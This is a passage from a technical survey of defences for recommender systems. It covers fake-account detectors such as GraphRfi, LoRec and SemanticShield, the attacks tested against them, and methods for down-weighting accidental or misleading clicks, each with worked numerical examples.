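This problem is hard to see in tests where many of the accounts are fake. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues reported that their detector had a precision of 0.989 on Yelp and 0.967 on Amazon film and television reviews, but 30% of the users in each dataset were fraudsters. Their figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 0.5% of genuine users on Yelp and 1.4% on Amazon. If those rates held on a site where 1% of accounts were fake, precision would be about 0.68 using the Yelp rate and 0.41 using the Amazon rate.

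Some older detectors have far higher false-alarm rates. One from 2009, PCA-VarSelect, looks for accounts that stand out after a statistical method compresses the table into a few dimensions. Li and colleagues tested it against six attacks on the MIND news data. On average, it flagged 44% of genuine readers and only 34% of fakes, which is worse than picking accounts at random.

### Deleting, down-weighting and reviewing

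A detector usually gives each account a score, and the site chooses the score above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more fakes but penalises more genuine customers, so the choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. If p is the probability that an account is fake, deleting it is worthwhile when p times the harm of leaving a fake in place exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of losing a genuine user's history. The site should therefore delete accounts with p above 0.1 if a missed fake does nine times as much harm as a wrongful deletion, and above 0.5 if the two are equally harmful. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and a classifier trained on data with a larger share of fakes than the site has will overstate them.

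Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a filter tuned to catch as many fake accounts as possible will also remove genuine users and can make recommendations worse. Down-weighting is less drastic because it gives each account a weight between 0 and 1 instead of deleting it.

However, down-weighting is still limited by how rare fake accounts are. In the example above, a flagged account is 84% likely to be genuine. Giving every flagged account a weight of 0.84 keeps most of the customers' data, but it also keeps 84% of the attack's influence. Down-weighting helps when the detector can separate near-certain fakes from doubtful cases, so that a few accounts lose almost all their weight and the rest lose little.

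Checking the 5,900 flagged accounts by hand would take one reviewer about 490 hours at five minutes each. An automatic second check can shorten the list. If its error rates matched the first detector's, it would leave about 900 fakes and 250 genuine users, raising precision from 16% to 78%. This assumes the two checks make mistakes independently. A second detector that uses the same statistics would probably flag the same lovers of obscure films, so the second check should use other evidence, such as when the accounts were opened or what their reviews contain.

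### Detecting fakes while the model trains

Training a recommender reveals how well it can predict each user's ratings, which a detector can't learn from the raw data alone. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues built GraphRfi, which trains a recommender and a detector together so that each improves the other. The recommender is a graph neural network, which treats users and items as points joined by ratings and builds each point's embedding from those of its neighbours. It starts with a list of behavioural statistics for each user, including the share of very high and very low ratings, the number of days between first and last rating, the helpfulness votes on their reviews and the length of their username.

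The detector receives the user's embedding and one further number, the average squared difference between her real ratings and the ones the recommender predicted. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues borrow from psychology the idea that genuine people behave consistently, so a user whose ratings the model keeps getting wrong is more likely to be a fraudster. A set of five small decision trees turns all this into g(u), the estimated probability that user u is genuine. The two parts share one loss:

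loss = the average over all ratings of g(u) × (r′ − r)² + λ × the average over labelled users of −ln P(u's true label)

Here r is the rating a user gave, r′ is the model's prediction and λ sets how much the detector's mistakes count. In tests on Yelp, a λ of 5 worked best.

The first term trains the recommender, scaling each user's errors by g(u), the probability that the user is genuine. If a fake account rates the target 5 and the model predicts 2, the squared error is 9. With g(u) at 0.1, it counts as 0.9, and its effect on the model's parameters shrinks by the same factor. The second term penalises the detector for every labelled user it misclassifies. Without it, the model could reduce its loss to zero by setting g(u) to zero for everyone.

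On Yelp, GraphRfi's rating errors were 0.8% lower than matrix factorisation's when the training data contained no fraudsters, and 15.5% lower when it contained all of them. The fraud labels are uncertain, however. The Yelp labels come from the site's own filter for fake reviews. For Amazon, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues counted a user as a fraudster if fewer than 30% of the votes on that user's reviews were "helpful", so this group may include many honest people who write poor reviews.

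An attacker can also make fake accounts predictable. Suppose a fake account rates the target 3 points above its predicted rating and rates 14 filler items within half a point of their predicted ratings. Its average squared error is at most (9 + 14 × 0.25) / 15, or about 0.83. A genuine user whose ratings are all one point from the predictions has an error of 1, so the fake account looks more consistent than the genuine one.

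### Using a language model's general knowledge

Supervised detectors learn only from the attacks in their training data. In *LoRec*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to add to this information with a large language model, whose training text includes a great deal about both fraud and ordinary shopping. LoRec, which is designed for sequential recommenders, gives the language model the titles and categories of the items in each user's history, with a prompt to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. It then uses the model's internal representation of the answer, a list of numbers, instead of the words.

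A second component, the calibrator, uses the recommender's embeddings and predictions for the same history to estimate the probability that the user is fake. It is trained on simulated bandwagon accounts labelled as fake and all the site's existing users labelled as genuine. One term in its training objective pulls its representation of each user towards the language model's. Another discourages extreme probabilities, because some of the "genuine" labels are probably wrong.

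LoRec keeps a counter for each user and updates it at intervals during training, so a user's weight doesn't depend on a single estimate. If a user's estimated probability of being fake is above the average for all users, the user's counter goes down by 1. The counters of the remaining users rise by equal shares of the total points lost. Each user's weight in the loss is σ(counter) divided by σ(starting value), where σ is the function from BPR that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

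If the counters start at 2 and a tenth of users score above the average at each check, the others gain 0.11 each time. After five checks, an account that was above the average every time has a counter of −3 and a weight of 0.05, while a customer who was above it once has a counter of 1.44 and a weight of 0.92. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that the average weight of fakes falls and that of genuine users rises, provided that fakes score higher on average and that the two groups' score distributions have certain shapes. The proof does not apply if the detector scores a new kind of fake lower than real customers.

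LLM4Dec is a simpler version that classifies accounts from the language model's representation alone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared both with GraphRfi, which they adapted to sequential data, on Amazon video-game purchases by 61,521 users. Fake accounts made up 1% of users, and the detectors were trained only on the bandwagon attack. The table gives the percentage of real users who had a target item in their top 50 recommendations, which was zero without an attack.

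| Defence | Random attack | Bandwagon attack | DP attack | Rev attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.889 | 0.904 | 0.458 | 0.858 |
| GraphRfi | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.506 | 0.950 |
| LLM4Dec | 0.303 | 0.235 | 0.319 | 0.432 |
| LoRec | 0.068 | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.080 |

The DP and Rev attacks use optimisation to choose the fake interactions. DP picks items that a poisoned copy of a recommender predicts, which undermines GraphRfi's assumption that fakes are unpredictable. GraphRfi left the target slightly more exposed than no defence. LoRec cut the number of users exposed to the target from about 280 to about 60. It barely affected accuracy, at least on clean news data, where the top-10 hit ratio was 11.33% with LoRec and 11.29% without.

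All four attacks were black-box, and none targeted LoRec. An attacker who expected a language model to examine her accounts could give a language model the same prompt herself and keep only the profiles it classified as harmless. A broader comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes GraphRfi and LLM4Dec as well as methods that don't try to detect fake accounts.

Detection can also happen after training. For recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, Cao and colleagues built a filter that classifies each sequence of items the system proposes as good or poor, so that the site can withhold the poor ones. The filter does not change the poisoned model. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that performance may suffer when the filter rejects entire sequences.

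### An attack designed around GraphRfi

GraphRfi is trained on accounts labelled as fake or genuine, but a site under attack does not know which accounts are fake. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used this weakness to break GraphRfi in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*. They assumed that the defender could correctly label 30% of the injected accounts and would mark the rest as genuine. Their Yelp data contains restaurant and hotel reviews by 38,063 people in Chicago, so an attack that added 1% fake accounts would leave about 266 of the 381 fakes labelled as genuine.

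The MetaC attack assumes that the attacker knows all the data and the recommendation algorithm. It starts by connecting every fake account to every item, with a probability for each possible rating from 1 to 5. It then trains a copy of the recommender for 100 steps, calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the target items' ranking, adjusts the probabilities and repeats. At the end, each fake account keeps the 15 ratings with the highest probabilities. Against undefended matrix factorisation on Amazon film and television reviews, with 1% fake accounts, MetaC put the target items in the top 50 for 96% of users, compared with 51% for the best earlier attack.

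With GraphRfi in place, MetaC also promoted its targets further than the earlier attacks did. Lai and colleagues tracked GraphRfi's suspicion scores for different kinds of account during training. Fakes with correct labels kept high scores, but the scores of fakes labelled as genuine fell steadily until they approached those of real customers, because the second term of the joint loss trains the detector to match its labels, including the wrong ones. The recommender then gave those fakes nearly full weight. MetaC does nothing in particular to disguise its accounts, so the fakes got through because they were not labelled as fake.

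Deleting the 30% of fakes that the defender had identified did not reliably help either. In some tests it protected GraphRfi no better than leaving them in, because the detector lost its examples of fake accounts.

Lai and colleagues' own defence, the Posterior-Detection Recommender (PDR), treats every label as uncertain. An account marked genuine starts with a 20% chance of being fake, and one marked fake starts with a 99% chance. A neural network combines this starting estimate with the account's behaviour to produce a revised probability, and the probability of being genuine becomes the account's weight in the recommender's loss. Once the network detects fakes well enough, PDR also adjusts the starting estimates of accounts the network is confident about. If the network gives an account marked genuine a 90% chance of being fake, one adjustment raises its starting estimate from 20% to 23.5%.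 The adjustments are small to limit the effect of any one confident mistake.

Lai and colleagues also added PDR to matrix factorisation and attacked it with MetaC, again with 1% fake accounts. The table gives the share of users who had a target item in their top 10. "Fixed labels" means the same detector trained as in GraphRfi, which treats every label as correct.

| Data | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, fixed labels | Attack, PDR |
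|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.214 | 0.701 | 0.339 | 0.309 |
| Amazon films and television | 0.183 | 0.606 | 0.563 | 0.539 |

On Yelp, PDR's Robustness Improvement was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the detector with fixed labels, so treating the labels as uncertain added little. On the Amazon data, PDR scored only 0.16, and more than half of all users still saw a target item in their top 10. PDR did much better on the same data against PoisonT, an older attack, reducing the targets' exposure from 0.352 to 0.200, close to the 0.183 without an attack.

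The Yelp result may also be specific to a small catalogue, since the dataset has only 201 businesses. Even before the attack, about a fifth of users had a target in their top 10. Lai and colleagues also did not redesign MetaC to exploit PDR. An attacker who knew about PDR could try to create accounts that the network would classify as genuine with high confidence, since PDR would then rate them as less suspicious at each step.

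### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The newest detectors rely heavily on language models, partly because these can judge whether a set of purchases makes sense for one person. SemanticShield first screens all accounts with two filters that need little computation. One flags users who are unusually similar to another user, and the other flags users with a large share of unpopular items. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions in each flagged user's history and classifies the account as real or fake. Li and colleagues trained a small model for this step using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They penalised missed fakes more than false alarms.

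They trained the detector on accounts produced by six attacks and tested it against the same six on three datasets. The table gives the average share of fake accounts caught, and then the share of genuine users wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| FAP | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| Large general model (Llama 3) | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
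| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99% / 0.24% | 100% / 0.51% |

SemanticShield's low false-alarm rates matter more than its near-perfect detection. If fakes equal 1% of genuine users, as Li and colleagues describe, about 93% of the accounts it flags would be fake on films, 81% on news and 66% on clothing. The true figure for news may be lower, because nearly all the detection rates they report are multiples of one-sixtieth. That suggests each test had about 60 fakes, although 1% of the 50,000 news readers would be 500. With only 60 fakes, the 0.24% false-alarm rate would mean 120 genuine readers were also flagged, so only about a third of the flagged accounts would be fake.

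SemanticShield also caught between 97% and 100% of the accounts from two attacks that it hadn't trained on. Those attacks date from 2021 and 2022, so they can't have been designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker would probably try to get past the two filters first, because an account that passes both never reaches the language model. The attacker could vary the profiles enough that they didn't closely resemble each other, and choose mostly popular filler items so that one unpopular target was a small share of each history.

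GuardAgent uses language models to detect manipulated product text in recommenders, rather than fake accounts. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GuardAgent* that existing detectors of hostile prompts either classified nearly everything as harmless or caught attacks but raised too many false alarms.

GuardAgent learns by comparing an honest product description with a manipulated one and identifying which is manipulated. After it collects a batch of mistakes, a language model reviews the reasoning behind them and rewrites the detector's rules in plain words, so security staff can read why it flagged a product. Half the descriptions in training are manipulated, but nearly all would be honest on a real site, so its false-alarm rate matters as much as SemanticShield's. The attacker in Yang, Xu and colleagues' threat model can query the recommender repeatedly and use its public output to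 improve her text, but she doesn't have GuardAgent's rules. This makes the threat model weaker than an adaptive attack on the detector.

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a central program directs a group of software agents, switches them between roles and adapts the campaign to the recommender it faces. With the same budgets as earlier attacks, it promoted its target items further and made representative detectors less effective. Detectors that score each account separately are poorly suited to such a campaign, because the program can spread suspicious behaviour across accounts so that no single profile stands out.

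## Removing or down-weighting accidental and misleading interactions

Removing fake accounts leaves the misleading clicks and purchases of real customers in place. Researchers estimate how common these are by comparing what people clicked or bought with what they did afterwards. In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) counted a click on a news article as misleading if the reader left within 10 seconds. For books and local businesses, they counted an interaction as misleading if the customer rated the book or business below 3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

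| Data | Interactions | Sign of dissatisfaction | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (news) | 419,491 | Left within 10 seconds | 59% |
| Yelp (restaurants and bars) | 1,672,520 | Rating below 3 | 16% |
| Amazon (books) | 2,714,021 | Rating below 3 | 7% |

Both rules are crude. A reader may need only five seconds to find a football score, and someone who gives one crime novel two stars may still love crime novels. The rating data also leave out anyone who bought a book, disliked it and never rated it. The news figure does agree with a 2018 study by Lu and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, which found that more than half of clicks on news did not reflect readers' preferences.

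Wang and colleagues also measured how much misleading interactions reduce recall. They trained NeuMF, which adds a neural network to matrix factorisation, once on all the interactions and once on only the satisfactory ones, then tested both versions on held-out data without misleading interactions. Training on only the satisfactory interactions raised recall@20 from 0.308 to 0.404 on news and from 0.0265 to 0.0293 on books. A perfect filter would therefore have raised recall by 31% on news and 11% on books.

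Most sites can't build that filter, because they have no rating or reliable reading time for most interactions. Purification methods try to infer which interactions are misleading from the other data. Most of them weight single interactions in the training loss, much as GraphRfi weights accounts:

total loss = the sum over all interactions of w(u, i) × loss(u, i)

Some methods change the record itself, for example by turning a click recorded as 1 into 0.65. The methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to set the weight.

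### High loss as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues used the model's errors as evidence that a click was accidental or misleading. They trained with cross-entropy, a loss that scores one item at a time, whereas BPR compares two. If the model predicts a click with probability p and the user did click, the loss is −ln p, so a click with a low predicted probability has a high loss.

NeuMF trained on the news data had clearly higher losses on misleading clicks than on satisfactory ones during roughly the first 1,000 training steps. By the end of training the losses were similar because the model had memorised the misleading clicks too, so a filter based on loss has to act early.

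Their method, Adaptive Denoising Training (ADT), has two forms. Truncated loss ignores the clicks with the highest losses. It starts by dropping nothing, so that the model can learn to tell the two groups apart, and then raises the drop rate steadily to a maximum:

drop rate = min(α × T, ε)

T is the number of training steps so far, α sets the pace, and ε is the maximum. Reweighted loss keeps every click but multiplies its loss by p^β, where β controls how sharply the weight falls as p decreases.

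Suppose a reader has clicked five books, and the model gives them the probabilities below. With a drop rate of 20%, truncated loss drops one of the five clicks. The last column uses a β of 0.2, which is within the range that worked best in Wang and colleagues' tests.

| Click | Probability | Loss | Weight, truncated | Weight, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.96 |
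| C | 0.6 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.79 |
| E | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.55 |

In ordinary training, click E accounts for 59% of the reader's total loss. Truncation reduces that share to zero, while reweighting reduces it only to 49%, so the one suspicious click still counts for about as much as the other four combined.

Wang and colleagues tested both forms on three recommenders. Averaged over the three datasets, truncated loss improved scores by between 5% and 13%, and reweighted loss by between 2% and 14%. On news, both fell well short of a perfect filter in recall@20. For example, truncated loss raised NeuMF's recall@20 from 0.308 to 0.316, closing less than a tenth of the gap to the 0.404 that clean data gave. It closed about two-thirds of the gap in NDCG@20, which suggests that it mainly improved the order near the top of the list.

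On the book data, the filter dropped nearly half of the misleading purchases, but only about 10% of the purchases it dropped were misleading. Dropping purchases at random would have achieved about half that precision. For example, in a log of 1,000 purchases, 50 of them misleading, a filter that drops 200 with 10% precision removes 20 misleading purchases and 180 satisfactory ones. The misleading share of the remaining purchases falls only from 5% to 3.75%.

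The gains on books look too large to come from cleaning alone. Truncated loss improved NeuMF's recall@50 by 18%, while removing every low-rated purchase improved its recall@20 by 11%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but part of truncated loss's benefit may come from making the model concentrate on purchases that are easy to predict. If the held-out purchases are also mostly easy to predict, recall would rise whether or not the dropped purchases were mistakes.

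### When the dropped click was genuine

Suppose clicks A to D were crime novels and click E was a gardening book, because the reader has just moved to a house with a garden. The model predicts crime novels for her, so the gardening book has a high loss, just as a misclick would, and truncated loss drops it.

The mistake then reinforces itself because the model never trains on click E. It keeps giving the gardening book a probability near 0.05, so the filter drops the click again in the next round. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern with truncated loss, where misleading purchases reached extremely high losses while the average loss stayed stable. A click that reflected a genuine new interest would also keep a high loss. The system also won't recommend gardening books, so the reader has fewer chances to click a second one and show that she is interested.

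Items with few interactions have high losses too, because the model has little data on them. Filtering by loss can therefore remove the little data these items have, which is also a fairness problem.

### Learned weights and second chances

Three later methods try to make better use of the training signal. *Self-Guided Learning to Denoise for Robust Recommendation* (2022) introduced SGDL, which collects the interactions that a model memorises early in training, before it starts to fit noise. SGDL estimates when that period ends, then uses the memorised interactions to guide how it weights all the others. Roughly, an interaction gets more weight if learning from it also helps the model predict the memorised set, so nobody has to choose a weighting formula by hand. However, the guide would consist of whatever the model finds easy to learn. For the reader above, that would be crime novels, and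 the gardening book would get little support.

BOD, from *Efficient Bi-Level Optimization for Recommendation Denoising* (2022), learns the weights through two levels of training. The inner level trains the recommender using the current weights, and the outer level adjusts the weights according to how well the resulting recommender performs. A small network generates the weights, because storing one for every interaction would take a lot of memory. Completing the inner training before each adjustment would take too long, so BOD compares gradients, the directions in which training would move the model. It is still slower than most alternatives.

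*Double Correction Framework for Denoising Recommendation* (2024) addresses the gardening problem more directly. Its method, DCF, is based on the observation that losses fluctuate during training and that some high-loss interactions are valuable because they reflect patterns the model hasn't yet learned. DCF therefore calculates a confidence interval for each interaction's loss and uses the lower end to decide whether to drop the interaction.

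For example, suppose one click has losses of 2.5, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.5 in four rounds of training, and another has losses of 4.0, 1.0, 3.5 and 1.5. Both average 2.5. If the lower end of the confidence interval is the average minus two standard errors, it is 2.4 for the steady click and 1.0 for the erratic one. With a threshold of 2, DCF would drop the steady click. It would keep the erratic one, because the model may still be learning to predict it.

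DCF also relabels interactions that it rates as almost certainly noise and returns them to the training data. This recovers some information that deletion would lose, but it makes errors more harmful. If DCF wrongly relabels the gardening click as a non-click, the model learns that the reader dislikes gardening books.

### Comparing each click with the same user's other clicks

All these methods can misclassify an unusual user as a noisy one. The model has a high loss on everything that someone with eclectic tastes clicks, so a filter with a single loss threshold for the whole site will drop many of her genuine clicks and few of a predictable user's mistaken ones.

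Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System*, measured how much the losses of genuine and random clicks overlap. They added random clicks equal to 30% of the genuine ones to the MIND news data and trained LightGCN, a graph neural network. With cross-entropy, 12% of both the genuine and the added clicks fell in the range where the two groups' losses overlapped. With BPR the figures rose to 20% and 18%, probably because a BPR loss also depends on which unclicked item the training step draws. When they compared each click only with the same user's other clicks, the overlap shrank to 4% and 3%.

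Their method, PLD, resamples each user's clicks without discarding any. At each training step it draws a small pool of the user's interactions at random, then picks one to train on:

chance of picking click i = exp(−lossᵢ / τ) / the sum of exp(−lossⱼ / τ) over the pool

A smaller τ favours low-loss clicks more strongly. If the pool is the reader's five clicks and τ is 1, PLD picks A 34% of the time, D 11% and E 2%. If τ is 0.1, it picks A 75% of the time, B 23%, D about once in 78,000 draws and E practically never. Zhang and colleagues found that results were stable only when τ was 0.1 or less. PLD is gentler than truncated loss on someone whose clicks all have similar losses, because it picks each click about equally often. It can be just as harsh on someone with one new interest.

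Zhang and colleagues prove that PLD trains on genuine clicks more often than ordinary training does if noisy clicks have higher losses on average and genuine clicks far outnumber them. The first condition may not hold for real noise. The added noisy clicks were random, whereas a click on a clickbait headline about a reader's favourite football team may have a lower loss than most of her genuine clicks.

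The table shows recall@20 on MIND with no noise added. Matrix factorisation appears twice, once trained with cross-entropy and once with BPR. DeCA, a 2022 method, trains two models and treats the interactions they agree on as reliable.

| Defence | Matrix factorisation, cross-entropy | Matrix factorisation, BPR | LightGCN, BPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0585 | 0.0658 | 0.0817 |
| Truncated loss | 0.0612 | 0.0359 | 0.0674 |
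| Reweighted loss | 0.0644 | 0.0716 | 0.0723 |
| DeCA | 0.0655 | 0.0714 | 0.0812 |
| BOD | 0.0681 | 0.0713 | 0.0809 |
| DCF | 0.0683 | 0.0710 | 0.0734 |
| PLD | 0.0731 | 0.0769 | 0.0837 |

*Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021), a later paper on ADT, states that both forms of the method can be applied to BPR. In this test, truncated loss helped with cross-entropy but nearly halved recall with BPR. With LightGCN, every method except PLD did worse than no defence.

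Changing the model often mattered more than cleaning the data. Matrix factorisation with BPR and no defence beat truncated loss, reweighted loss and DeCA with cross-entropy, and LightGCN with no defence beat matrix factorisation with any of the defences. The comparison somewhat favours PLD, because Zhang and colleagues tuned its settings but took the other methods' settings from their original papers. A drop rate chosen for one dataset and loss may have been wrong for another.

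### Using what the items are about

The model's loss can't distinguish a gardening book from a misclick, because it reflects only past behaviour. Methods that read item descriptions have more to go on. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Aware Denoising*, propose SAID, which joins the titles of a user's ten most recent items into a short text profile. A small language model converts the profile and the clicked item's description into lists of numbers, and SAID measures their similarity s. The click's weight is

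w = α + (1 − α) × σ(β × (s − μ))

Here σ is the same function as in BPR, μ is the average similarity across the training data, β sets how sharply the weight changes with similarity, and α is the minimum weight. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 5. If the average similarity is 0.3, a click with a similarity of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.89, and one with a similarity of 0 gets 0.51.

In tests on DeepFM, a model that predicts whether a user will click, SAID raised AUC more than truncated loss did. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. On MovieLens-1M, SAID raised AUC from 0.782 to 0.795, and truncated loss raised it to 0.789. On Amazon books, SAID raised it from 0.716 to 0.731, and truncated loss raised it to 0.723.

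The minimum weight protects new interests. Performance fell when Yang and colleagues set it to zero, which would reduce the weight of the unrelated click in the example above from 0.51 to 0.18. They attribute the drop to the loss of valid exploratory clicks. Even with the minimum, SAID gives the reader's first gardening book less weight than another crime novel. It also can't detect misleading items that match the profile, so a badly written crime novel with an appealing title would get nearly full weight.

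Language models can also produce examples of noise for a filter to learn from. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, built such a system in three steps:

1. A language model reads the histories of about 1,000 users and writes a profile of each one's tastes and habits.
2. A recommender gives each simulated user a list of items, and the language model picks some that the user might click for reasons other than preference. The reasons are misclicks, curiosity, an enticing description, popularity and a high position in the list. In further rounds, it also produces items that look like a good match but aren't, using feedback on which ones the filter missed.
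3. A filter trains on the simulated clicks, labelled as noise, and the same users' real clicks, labelled as genuine. It then removes suspected noise from the whole dataset.

Because the simulated users choose from a recommended list, their misclicks fall on items that a real person might have seen. The table gives recall@10 for LightGCN. LLaRD, an earlier method that also uses a language model, was the strongest competitor on this measure.

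| Defence | DBbook2014 | Book-Crossing | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.067 | 0.156 |
| LLaRD | 0.239 | 0.081 | 0.190 |
| ANCHOR | 0.251 | 0.108 | 0.202 |
| ANCHOR, random items in place of simulated noise | 0.196 | 0.054 | 0.144 |

In the last row, the filter learned from items chosen at random, and the recommender did worse than with no filter. Random clicks therefore seem to be poor training data for a filter that has to recognise real noise.

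Li and colleagues did not compare the simulated noise with clicks that people later regretted, so their results don't show that it resembles real mistakes. They also count any recorded rating as a positive interaction, even a low one, so some of the test items are films that users disliked. The filter learns to treat every real click as genuine, although some must be mistakes. By design, it also learns to treat clicks made out of curiosity as noise. The instructions describe these clicks as momentary and unrelated to lasting taste, but the click on the gardening book would have looked much the same on the day the reader made it.

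### New videos at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, receives tens of millions of new videos a day. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* that feedback on new videos is particularly unreliable. New videos were 37.7% more numerous among the tenth of videos with the highest clickbait scores than among the tenth with the lowest. They also made up a 28.3% larger share of the last three positions in a browsing session than of the first three, so a viewer who never reached one might appear to have rejected it.

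Chen and colleagues argue that loss-based filters can't help here, because new videos have high losses simply for being new. Their method, DIF, corrects the labels instead. For each video that is at most 24 hours old and has fewer than 50,000 views, it finds older videos with similar content, and uses the viewer's predicted interest in them to estimate how much she would like the new one. The estimate gives more weight to the most similar videos. DIF then mixes it with what she actually did:

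corrected label = (1 − w) × recorded label + w × estimated label, where w = t / (t + 1)

The value t is the model's loss on the recorded label multiplied by a newness factor, which is close to 1 for a video with few interactions and falls towards 0 as they accumulate. Suppose a viewer opens a new video to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, but her estimated interest in similar videos is 0.1. The loss is 0.69. With a newness factor of 0.9, t is 0.62 and w, the weight on the estimate, is 0.38, so the recorded label of 1 becomes 0.65. For an established video with a newness factor of 0.01, the label falls only to 0.99. The same formula raises the label when someone skips a video that she would probably have liked. Since DIF keeps t below 1, the estimate never outweighs the viewer's recorded behaviour.

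In offline tests on the items with the fewest interactions, DIF raised LightGCN's recall@20 from 0.19% to 0.33% on Amazon sports goods and from 0.11% to 0.52% on TikTok videos. The relative gains are large, but LightGCN still found only about one in 200 of the hidden TikTok interactions. DIF also improved LightGCN by 70% on the more popular sports goods, whose labels it is supposed to leave almost unchanged, so something other than label correction may have contributed. Chen and colleagues compared DIF with two general methods for noisy data and one for new items, but not with ADT, PLD or DCF. Their argument that loss-based filters fail on new items is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

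Chen and colleagues also ran an online test from 12 to 16 January 2025, comparing DIF with Kuaishou's existing system on a service with hundreds of millions of daily users. For new videos, watch time rose by 2.9%, long views by 2.7% and comments by 2.4%. Very short views fell by 2.0%, as a defence against clickbait should produce. An online test is stronger evidence than an offline score because it doesn't depend on a held-out set that may contain noise. However, the test lasted only five days, and they report neither the underlying numbers nor the effect on older videos, which compete for the same places in the feed.

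### Choosing how much to drop

The known amount of noise is a poor guide to the best drop rate. Only 7% of the Amazon book purchases had low ratings, but truncated loss worked best with a maximum drop rate between 10% and 30% on the book and Yelp data, and performance fell sharply above 40%. On the news data, where 59% of clicks were misleading, dropping 30% of clicks would leave 41% of the remainder misleading, even if it removed only misleading ones. Wang and colleagues assume that misleading interactions are a minority, and consider data that break this assumption unsuitable for training a recommender.

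Discarding genuine data lowers performance surprisingly little when there is plenty of it. In *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection*, Tran, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained click-prediction models on 1% of three large datasets. Their method picks interactions that represent the whole dataset, corrects doubtful labels as it goes, and then removes the interactions the model is least certain about. The resulting models reached 93% to 95% of the performance of models trained on all the data. But the 5% to 7% loss is larger than most of the gains in the PLD comparison, and a customer with only a dozen purchases has no redundant data.

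A fixed drop rate also applies to users with little noise in their data. If a site drops the highest-loss 10% of each user's interactions, a customer who never misclicks still loses a tenth of her history. Down-weighting with a minimum weight, as in SAID, limits that harm. A site that drops interactions can cap the number it removes per user and exempt users with short histories.

A site can choose a drop rate by comparing several on validation data, starting from zero and always including two controls. The first is the undefended backbone, tuned as carefully as the defended version. Truncated loss would have failed this check with BPR in the PLD comparison, but it helped LightGCN with BPR on all three datasets in the ANCHOR experiments, so a result from one site or paper may not carry over to another. The second control drops the same number of interactions at random. If the filter does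 no better than that, it isn't identifying noise.

Purification can also go wrong while the overall score rises. If a site has reading times, returns or ratings for even a small sample of interactions, it can check how many of the dropped ones were unsatisfactory, as Wang and colleagues did when they found a precision of 10%. It can also check whether readers whose gardening click was dropped later click more gardening books about as often as readers whose click was kept. If they do, the filter is deleting real interests. A high share of new or obscure items among the dropped interactions is another warning, because it suggests the filter is responding to a lack of data.

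Validation data need the same care as training data. *Efficient Bi-Level Optimization for Recommendation Denoising* acknowledges that BOD can't identify noise in the test set. Noisy test data can give higher scores to models that reproduce users' mistakes, which can lead a site to choose too low a drop rate. Wang and colleagues avoided this by removing interactions with short reading times or low ratings from their test data. A site can do the same with whatever evidence of satisfaction it has, even if that evidence covers too few interactions to train on.

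## Making training less sensitive to noise

A filter such as truncated loss classifies each click as genuine or noise, and it can misclassify a click that reflects a new interest. Regularisation and self-supervised learning avoid this classification by training on every interaction and changing the loss so that no single one has much influence on the model.

### Penalising large parameters

The commonest form of regularisation penalises the size of the model's parameters, which in matrix factorisation are the entries of the embeddings:

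total loss = error on the data + λ × the sum of the squared parameters

A larger λ keeps the parameters closer to zero. The penalty that Rendle and colleagues add to BPR is of this kind.

A much simplified example shows why penalizing large weights helps. Suppose a recommender stores one number, w, for a reader's interest in each subject, and each click on the subject adds an error of (1 − w)². After n clicks, the loss including the penalty λw² is n(1 − w)² + λw², which is smallest when w = n / (n + λ). With λ = 2, twenty clicks on crime novels give an interest of 0.91, while one misclick on a golf manual gives 0.33. Without the penalty, both would be 1.

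The penalty shrinks an interest most when there is least evidence for it, so it weakens scattered errors. However, the reader's first gardening book gets the same 0.33 as the misclick. Raising λ to 20 would cut both to 0.05, but it would also cut her interest in crime novels to 0.5.

### Changing how errors add up

With an ordinary squared error, a few badly predicted items can dominate training. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 method for rating data that uses the R1-norm instead:

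loss = the sum over items of √(the sum over users of (r − r′)²) + the sum of the squared parameters

Here r is a user's rating and r′ is the model's prediction. The square root gives the Euclidean length of the vector of errors on one item. Zhang and colleagues write this objective and the general one for regularisation as maximisations, but both are losses, so training minimises them.

Suppose 25 people rated a novel and the model is 2 points off for each of them. The squared errors add up to 100, and the length of the error vector is the square root of that, so the novel adds 10 to the loss instead of 100. If the model is only 0.2 off for each of 25 ratings of a second novel, that novel adds 1 under either method. The first novel therefore counts 10 times as much as the second instead of 100 times.

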